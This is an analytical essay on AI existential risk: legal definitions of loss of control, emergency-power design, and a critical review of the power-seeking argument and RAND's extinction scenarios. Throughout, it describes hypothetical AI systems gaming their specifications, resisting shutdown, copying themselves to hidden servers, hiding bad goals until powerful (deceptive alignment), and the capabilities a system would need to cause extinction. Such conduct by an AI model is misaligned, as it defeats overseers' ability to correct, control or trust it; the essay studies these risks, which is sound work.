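# Existential risk from AI and the legal definition of threats to human survival

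## What existential risk and emergency powers mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Philosophers began to treat such risks as a distinct subject in the early 2000s, with nuclear war, engineered diseases and superhuman machine intelligence among the leading cases. More recently, California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers have all addressed the possibility of people losing control of an advanced AI system, as the safety organisation Apollo Research noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

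An emergency power is an authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, for a limited time and under stated conditions. Governments use such powers in wars, floods and epidemics. A government that wanted one for AI would have to specify the danger, the evidence needed to establish it and who may act. Philosophers wrote their definitions of existential risk for other purposes, and some of those definitions are poorly suited to this one.

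### Existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. An "endurable" risk may do great damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A "terminal" risk kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), also by Bostrom, restated the definition, adding that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development.

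Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which brought the idea to a general readership, defines existential risks more briefly, as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute about the book, Ord explained "potential" as the set of all futures that people could still bring about. Extinction shrinks that set to one future, in which humans make no more choices.

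"Potential" is an awkward word for a statute because applying it requires a judgment about which futures are worth having. Bostrom openly accepted the odd consequence that it would be an existential disaster if humanity never developed advanced technology. A clause that copied the 2002 definition could therefore, read literally, cover a sufficiently broad and permanent ban on AI. The definition is also vague about who has to survive. Ord would count digital successors as humanity's heirs if they could realise what humanity could have realised, so the end of *Homo sapiens* would not always be an existential catastrophe. US law avoids both problems by counting only extinction.

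### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The definition covers three outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines them separately because an argument for one may not support the others.

Extinction means that no humans are left alive. A disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not be extinction. People live far apart, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the cause would reach the last survivors and why none of them could adapt.

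In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery does not require restoring today's institutions or machines.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster if institutions handed decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could reverse the arrangement. Delegation does not meet the definition if people can still replace the system or change its objectives.

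Ord's own third category is slightly different: an unrecoverable dystopia, a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord's test is how bad the permanent state is, while Sienicki and Sienicki's is who is in control. The two often coincide, though a benevolent AI government that nobody could remove would meet the second test and perhaps not the first. A drafter who writes "loss of human control" has adopted the second test, perhaps without realizing it.

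Not everyone accepts that the outcomes are equally bad, either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' essay on *The Precipice* cites the procreation asymmetry, the view in population ethics that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is not in itself good. Someone who holds this view might find a peaceful extinction acceptable but a permanent dystopia terrible. The reviewer concludes that more ethical views agree on preventing dystopia than on reducing existential risk as a whole, and adds that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other sources. If that is right, a law that covers only extinction leaves out the outcome that the widest range of ethical views would want to prevent.

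All three outcomes differ from a catastrophe that allows recovery. According to figures Ord gave the Future of Life Institute, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, yet European civilisation did not collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), says catastrophic risk starts at roughly that scale, with about 10% of the world's population affected, and reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. Bostrom considered even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade recoverable, though he called it extremely horrible. Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends on whether humanity could recover, not on how many people die. AI statutes still mostly use deaths or sums of damage, because officials can count them.

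Permanence is much harder to establish. A society that has failed to recover after fifty years may still recover after a hundred, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Anyone who declares an outcome existential while there is still time to prevent it is making a forecast. The same paper sets out what the forecast has to cover:

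P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance that humanity still avoids all three permanent outcomes after C has happened. The equation separates prevention, which lowers P(C), from preparation for recovery, which raises Q, but it does not estimate the risk. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, where no catastrophe occurs. An emergency clause triggered only by mass death or a set sum of damage will never apply to that case.

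### Frontier models, misalignment and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since overtaken it. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so the term is hard to use in a definition that has to last.

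Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. A coding system told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, where the system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. In 2002, Bostrom gave the extreme example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Neither example involves malice. Misalignment differs from misuse, where the system does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm.

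Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily regain control. For example, if an AI agent copied itself onto rented servers that its operators did not know about, switching off the original would no longer stop the agent.

Official texts differ on how hard it must be to regain control before a situation counts as loss of control. The EU's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, sets a much stricter condition, that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it limits emergency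 planning to the gravest cases.

The gap matters in practice. Under the EU wording, some AI products already on the market could plausibly count as out of control, since they do not always follow directions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds it implausible that the report's 2025 definition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", would cover any of them. Its own answer is a scale with three degrees:

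- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, below the level that US agencies treat as a national event.
- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Permanent disempowerment does not fit anywhere on the scale, because it need not kill anyone but cannot be undone. The middle of the three degrees may be the most useful for emergency law, because it describes an event grave enough to justify unusual powers but still open to intervention.

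### The five parts of an emergency clause

Any clause that grants an emergency power has to specify what kind of threat it covers, what evidence is required, who decides, what measures are allowed and what limits apply. If the clause omits one of these, whoever uses the power will decide it under pressure. Section 319 of the US Public Health Service Act, which authorizes the declaration of a federal public health emergency, is a short and often-used example.

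| Part | Question it answers | Section 319 |
|---|---|---|
| Category of threat | What kind of danger opens the power? | A disease or disorder that presents a public health emergency, or another such emergency, including a significant outbreak of infectious disease or a bioterrorist attack |
| Test of evidence | What facts must someone find, and how firmly? | The Secretary's own determination; the text sets no number of cases or deaths and no standard of proof |
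| Person who decides | Who makes the finding, and whom must they consult? | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, after such consultation with public health officials as may be necessary |
| Measures allowed | What may the government now do? | "Appropriate action", including grants, contracts and investigations into cause, treatment and prevention |
| Limits | When does the power end, who reviews it and who hears of it? | It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it; Congress receives written notice within 48 hours |

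The clause allowed Alex Azar, then the Secretary, to declare an emergency over the new coronavirus on January 31, 2020, when the United States had confirmed fewer than ten cases. The declaration had a 90-day limit, but successive renewals kept the emergency in force for more than three years, until May 2023.

The parts have to balance one another. Section 319 requires very little evidence, which is tolerable because it mostly allows funding, contracts and research. It does not by itself let the Secretary quarantine anyone. A power to make a company switch off a product that millions of people use would burden those subject to it far more, and one official's determination alone would seem too weak a basis for it. The drafter could require stronger evidence, shorten the order, or give a court or legislature an early say, though each of these has a drawback, usually delay.

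Review is the weakest part of section 319. Congress receives notice of the determination but does not have to approve it, and the text does not limit the number of renewals.

### Acting before the harm is visible

Azar could point to a virus that laboratories had identified. Patients were in hospital, and the virus's effects were already visible in another country. Emergency powers usually become available after an event has begun and officials have measured it, but an existential threat may have to be stopped before there is any such event to measure.

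Bostrom argued that people usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, which cannot work when humanity could not recover from the first failure. Ord likewise calls for foresight in place of trial and error, since these risks "allow no second chances". Trial and error also works only while people still feel the effects of the last error, Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), and the will to pay for defences fades within a few elections or generations. COVID-19 caught governments unready although experts had predicted such a pandemic. For human extinction, there is no earlier case to remember. Bostrom expected democracies to find it hard to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the danger, and warned that the demonstration "might itself be the end".

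Humanity cannot learn from its own extinction, but it can learn from near misses, so this argument is weaker about the events that lead up to extinction. In October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The flotilla's commander, who happened to be aboard, refused. Ord presents the story as one that came to light only recently, which matters to drafters because others cannot learn from a near miss until someone reports it. Smaller failures of AI systems could also provide warnings, if their operators notice them and have to disclose them.

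A decision-maker could also look for dangerous conditions instead of waiting for an event. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and access that a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. No harm has occurred at that point, but an official can already investigate what a system can do and what its operators have connected it to. A 90-day power suits an outbreak reasonably well because outbreaks end, but a state of vulnerability could last as long as the systems do, and Apollo Research wants safeguards that hold for all of that time. An emergency order can hold off the danger for a few months, after which the danger returns unless ordinary regulation takes over.

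A clause that lets officials act on estimates of risk will also sometimes stop a project that would have harmed nobody. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can act only on their best current estimate, and theirs did not rule the disaster out. Bostrom extends this reasoning to a hypothetical general-purpose machine that builds objects to atomic precision, which somebody would sooner or later use to make a self-replicating weapon. If a country went ahead with such machines and refused adequate regulation, Bostrom would defend a pre-emptive attack on it once persuasion had failed, even if the country had not built or planned any weapon. The attack would use no more force than necessary, and the country's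 people would perhaps be compensated. The 1945 test went ahead and showed that the fear was unfounded, but an official who halts an AI project in time may never learn whether it was dangerous.

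## Testing the argument that advanced AI could escape human control

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI is about systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and take power from people to achieve them. Bostrom set out much of it in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Recent critics mostly address a later version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Combining the main versions gives six steps:

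1. AI systems come to exceed people at planning, research and other work that brings power.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Power and continued operation help with most goals, so systems with unintended goals tend to seek both.
4. The people in charge fail to notice and correct the problem in time.
5. Competition pushes developers to build and release the systems anyway.
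6. The systems gain so much power that humanity permanently loses its own.

Defenders of the argument stress different steps. Bostrom is the main source for the claim about power, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the claim about goals. Carlsmith adds that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that misaligned ones may still look attractive to deploy. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical review of the argument, Thorstad (2026) counts the machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among those who share the overall concern.

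Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the conclusion with the most confidence, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Gallow quotes this line in *Instrumental Divergence* and notes that Bostrom is less committal.

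If an objection defeats one step, the whole argument fails unless a weaker version of that step would still support the conclusion, as it would for several of the steps.

### Exceeding people at planning and research

Carlsmith counts AI systems as advanced if they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy as examples.

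Some critics have doubted that anyone could build such systems. Progress has weakened this objection more than any other. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But these results in mathematics and software do not settle how AI compares with people at strategy or persuasion.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. If this prediction clearly failed, they would lose one of their main reasons for thinking that human supervisors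 can keep up with AI.

A more durable objection is that ever-faster growth usually levels off. A 1960 model of world population, based on the growth of its time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The objection applies to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would produce an "intelligence explosion". It also applies to one of Bostrom's models, in which machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double, but is a thousand times greater just before month 18 and then heads towards infinity.

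*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself this fast. First, the claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Third, a single slow component can limit the speed of a whole system. Speeding up nine-tenths of a program, for example, makes it at most ten times faster. Fourth, chipmakers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have produced roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

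AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so Good's feedback loop is no longer purely hypothetical. This weakens the complaint about missing evidence, but the bottlenecks remain, because a faster researcher still has to wait for chips, electricity and experimental results. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change a model's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

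The takeover argument requires only that an AI system eventually overtake its supervisors, even if this takes ten years. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on self-improvement than earlier writers did. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the claim that people will fail to notice the problem in time, because slow progress gives them longer to notice it.

### Unintended goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is right, developers cannot assume that a very capable system will have good aims. They have to instil those aims through training, which works by rewarding behaviour, and rewards are as open to specification gaming as instructions are. Researchers once rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines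 the same mistake on a larger scale, where a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

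Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts that they apply to capable systems. Language models understand instructions and moral reasons much better than an agent in a simple game does. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o Russell's cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, the model refused and gave sensible reasons. Newer models are even better at this, which strengthens the objection to Russell's example and makes a catastrophe caused by a machine taking its orders too literally look less likely than it once did.

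The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence about goals. It shows that the model can describe what people would want, but a system with quite different goals could do the same. It doesn't show that the model would act on that description over a long task when it had something to gain from doing otherwise.

Thorstad's other point is that misalignment can be too slight to matter. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values some other goal enough to outweigh it. According to Thorstad, no known case of a misfired goal comes close, and many involve very simple systems. Defenders of the argument therefore still have to explain why errors in training would be large as well as common.

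Another doubt is whether AI systems have goals at all. Gallow notes that most technology works without wanting anything, and asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic in the same way. Thorstad adds that many versions of the argument assume agents that act as if they were maximising a single score, which may be a poor description of AI. Carlsmith tries to make the argument without that assumption. By contrast, Cappelen and Dever, whose work Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite, argue that current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

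The capabilities of AI systems in late 2026 only partly weaken this doubt. A system that works on one software project for a day has to keep to an objective for that long, whether or not philosophers would call it a goal. But an objective that a user sets and that lapses by evening is not a lasting goal of the system's own. The takeover argument requires a more persistent goal, or at least a task that lasts long enough and gives the system enough access to do lasting damage while carrying it out.

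### Why power serves many goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for almost any end. Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation, preserving one's goals, better technology and more resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this idea mathematically. A small example adapted from the paper shows how it works.

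Suppose that a system cares only about where it ends up. If it lets its operators switch it off, it reaches one end state, "off". If it stays on, it can go to any one of three other end states, A, B or C. Nobody knows what the system values, so give each of the four states a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. By symmetry, each state has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. The system does best by accepting shutdown only when "off" comes out on top. In the other three cases out of four, it does best by staying on. With *n* end states available to a system that stays on, the general result is:

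P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

The figure is 99 per cent for 99 such states. Staying on keeps more states within reach, so the best one is more likely to be among them, even though the system in this example neither fears death nor values being on.

The result does not depend on the random draw. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to A, B or C. The paper's theorems extend this kind of count to a large class of environments. They compare the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, and in that sense "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of others open. Most reward functions favour survival, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

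Turner and colleagues define power as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged across many possible goals. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for the "off" state and 3/4 for a position from which the agent can choose among three end states. This is a narrower idea than power over people. They only conjecture that agents seeking this kind of power would gather resources at the expense of others, and they concede that researchers do not yet formally understand when such agents would disempower anyone else.

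The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless dormant states that the system can never leave. If nine dormant states replaced the one "off" state in the example, they would have nine of the twelve chances, and shutdown would be best three times in four. Either developers can remove the danger this way, or a sophisticated system would treat the dormant states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never good evidence about what the system would do.

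The second answer is more plausible, and it leaves the defender with the less mathematical claim that most goals people give to machines, such as curing a disease or running a company, require the machine to keep working. That seems true, but it is a claim about the goals people choose, and no theorem about rearranged rewards establishes it.

### Whether trained systems resemble random draws

Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular goal, but sets the concern aside. *Instrumental Divergence* grants the defenders' assumption that goals are drawn at random and examines how much of Bostrom's list then follows.

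Gallow's analysis supports some of the argument. In a single choice between two acts, with no further decisions, random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. The three-in-four result above arises because the system can choose again after it stays on. When choices come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, a bias towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

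Keeping options open can even conflict with survival. Suppose a system can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so a system with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

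Some critics reject even the part of the list that Gallow keeps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a purely rational system need not resist retraining, one of the main ways developers would hope to correct it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support a dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis.

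Thorstad takes up the concern that Gallow leaves aside, and argues that the number of bad goals a machine could have is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her. One can add blackmail and murder to the list of things the person might have done, until nearly all rearrangements of their values favour a crime. That does not make the person more likely to commit one, because their upbringing made criminal values improbable.

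Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward but replying that one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. Researchers have since tried to bring the mathematics closer to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from ideal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further extensions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency to seek power holds for a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) counted only goals compatible with a system's training, and argued that an agent that had learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

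The last of these is the best reply to Thorstad. Training covers only some situations. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in those situations but different behaviour elsewhere, so a system can behave well throughout training and still have a goal that nobody chose. How serious this problem is depends on how wide a range of goals is compatible with good behaviour in training. Thorstad expects broader training to keep narrowing that range, as it does for people. The theorems cannot settle whether he is right, because they describe tendencies across many possible goals, not the goals of any particular system. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not, in general, aim at reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

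Even an AI system that seeks power may not seek enough of it to threaten humanity. Thorstad gives the example that he would find money useful but does not rob banks, because he cares about other things too. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. On this view, proponents of the argument have to show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and the theorems do not show this.

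Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but limited use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A state may spare its neighbours partly because it could not conquer them easily. If so, good behaviour from weaker AI systems is an uncertain guide to the behaviour of stronger ones, and this part of the objection loses force as capabilities grow.

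### Noticing the problem in time

Defenders of the argument give two reasons why developers might miss a bad goal that they would otherwise correct. Researchers still cannot confidently read a large model's goals from its internal workings, and a system with bad goals could have an incentive to hide them. It might behave well during testing and pursue those goals once it had enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

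Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested machines. They imagine a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. On this view, any system given an important role will already have behaved acceptably in many less important ones.

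A series of tests is a good answer to the worry about over-literal machines but does little to address the worry about deception. It removes systems that misbehave during tests, but a system that behaves well until the stakes are high would be the most likely to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Defenders can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to watch it, both before and after release. Whether these methods work well enough is better judged from tests and incidents than from philosophy.

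*AI as Normal Technology* also disputes that safety depends entirely on the model's goals. Even a badly misaligned system needs access to money, equipment or other computers before it can do much harm. The essay proposes restricting this access with ordinary engineering methods: permissions that give a program only what its task requires, circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit, audits, and monitoring that alerts a person to unusual activity. A person need not approve every action, because a reviewer who had to do so would end up approving them without properly checking.

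These defences are worth having whichever side is right about goals. But they depend on the system not outmatching the people and programs that guard it, and the two sides disagree most about this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but deny that people working with AI tools will fall far behind AI working alone.

### Competition and the pace of adoption

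The last part of the argument concerns what developers and their customers do under pressure. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two objections is that adoption is slow. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to reorganise them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt AI even more slowly, often for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

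Their other objection is that competition often rewards safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left the business. Regulation helped by holding companies responsible for their accidents. They admit that social media went differently, because nobody could easily trace a social harm to a particular product, and they leave out military AI. Both exceptions matter because an AI system that slowly gained influence would be hard to blame for any single harm, and armed forces have the strongest reasons not to fall behind.

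The claims about slow adoption are mostly sound, and progress in mathematics or programming does not refute them. The objection has weakened for software, however. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether slow adoption shows that AI is an ordinary technology, since a technology's effects can be gradual at first and unusual later. Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that by "normal" they do not mean trivial or predictable. They want institutions to be resilient, meaning able to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

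A dangerous system may also not need wide adoption to do harm. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of a misaligned system. If it runs inside the laboratory that built it, with access to the laboratory's computers and code, slow adoption in hospitals offers no protection. Their argument that AI spreads slowly is therefore strong against predictions of sudden economic upheaval, but much weaker against the loss of control of a single powerful system.

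### What a decision-maker must believe

To act on this argument, a decision-maker has to believe that AI will exceed its supervisors at enough of the work that brings power, that training will sometimes produce a capable system with goals that conflict with human control, and that such a system will act on those goals when it has the chance. They must also believe that the usual checks could miss such a system, and that somebody will run it with enough access to do harm. They do not have to accept the boldest claims, that there will be an intelligence explosion or that most possible goals are dangerous. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways, which is compatible with most systems behaving well.

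The argument establishes an existential risk only if the harm would also become permanent and include all of humanity. For that to happen, one rogue system would have to overcome opposition from people and from AI systems that still did what people wanted, or many systems would have to fail in similar ways at about the same time. This is the least supported step in the argument. A legal power aimed at bounded loss of control, in which the damage is great but people can still contain it, does not depend on this step.

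How firmly someone must believe the argument depends on what they propose to do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. Even a modest belief in the argument would justify funding that research, as well as better monitoring and computer security, which would be useful even if the argument turned out to be wrong.

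An order to halt an AI system requires more justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. They mainly have misuse in mind, where someone other than the model's developer carries out the attack. A developer that was losing control of its own system would be directly responsible for the danger, so that part of their objection would not apply. But an emergency order against that developer would still rest on a forecast and might bypass the legislature.

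## Tracing how AI could lead to extinction or permanent loss of human power

An AI system could escape its operators, or help someone kill millions of people, and humanity could still recover. The outcome would be existential only if something else then killed the survivors or stopped them from regaining what they had lost. Some researchers have looked for ways AI could kill everyone. Others think it more likely that people would survive but lose control of their future.

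### Whether AI could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the first possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

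They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The three scenarios gave different results, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report:

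- *Nuclear war.* The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- *Engineered pathogens.* They could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
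- *Deliberate change to the climate.* Ordinary warming would leave places to live, if only near the poles. Mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases might not, and the team called this "a true extinction threat". It was unclear to them what AI would contribute.

The climate result nearly refutes the hypothesis, but it is mainly about the gases. A determined state might pose the same threat without AI.

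In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing. The fourth may be hardest to obtain, because the electricity and data centres that AI depends on would probably shut down well before the last survivors died.

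Today's systems are some way from meeting these conditions. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The article lists long-term planning, concealment and resistance to shutdown among the abilities that would have to improve. Improving these abilities would help an AI deceive people, but would not enable it to run a power station without staff.

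RAND's conclusion rests on only three known methods, and nobody can test how many others a more capable system might find. It also assumes that people would still be in charge when the attack began. A system that had already taken control would have no inspectors to evade and no deadline. RAND also accepts that a collapse could lead to extinction later, because a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

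They also concluded that extinction by these means is not plausible unless someone or something intends it. This does not necessarily contradict Sienicki and Sienicki's view that catastrophic risk from AI requires no intention to harm, because their view also covers collapse and disempowerment, and a system could intend extinction without hatred. If a misaligned system decided to remove people because they might switch it off, extinction would be one of its objectives, even if only as a means to another goal. RAND's finding makes extinction unlikely only as an accidental by-product.

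Vermeer opposes halting AI development to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures would help whether or not the threat came from AI. The study suggests that an emergency clause drafted to require proof of an extinction threat would almost never apply.

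### Several endpoints instead of a death toll

RAND counted only the death of every human. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, which examines how safeguards could fail, Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes. Ranking catastrophes by deaths would put a disaster from which people could recover as worse than the permanent disempowerment of a large, healthy population.

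In their notation, the existential event is

E = E(extinction) ∪ E(collapse) ∪ E(disempowerment)

where the last two are permanent. Humanity avoids E only by avoiding all three, and the chance of doing so depends on how they are related. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance. If they were independent, humanity would avoid all three about 73 per cent of the time. If they always occurred together, the figure would be 90 per cent, and if they never did, 70 per cent. Anyone who multiplies three separate estimates is assuming independence, which is hard to defend when a single collapse could bring about the other two.

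The analysis then breaks the route from an accident to a permanent loss into stages:

hazard → real-world effects → spread → failed intervention → catastrophe → failed recovery → permanent outcome

Each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. Suppose that hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same AI model. A flaw in it could disable all of them at once, or a failure at the power companies could bring down the others. Either would explain how the harm spread, but not why people could not repair the damage and rebuild. The stages can overlap, and the paper does not estimate how likely any of them is. Its method is most useful for finding the stage that an argument has skipped, which is often failed recovery.

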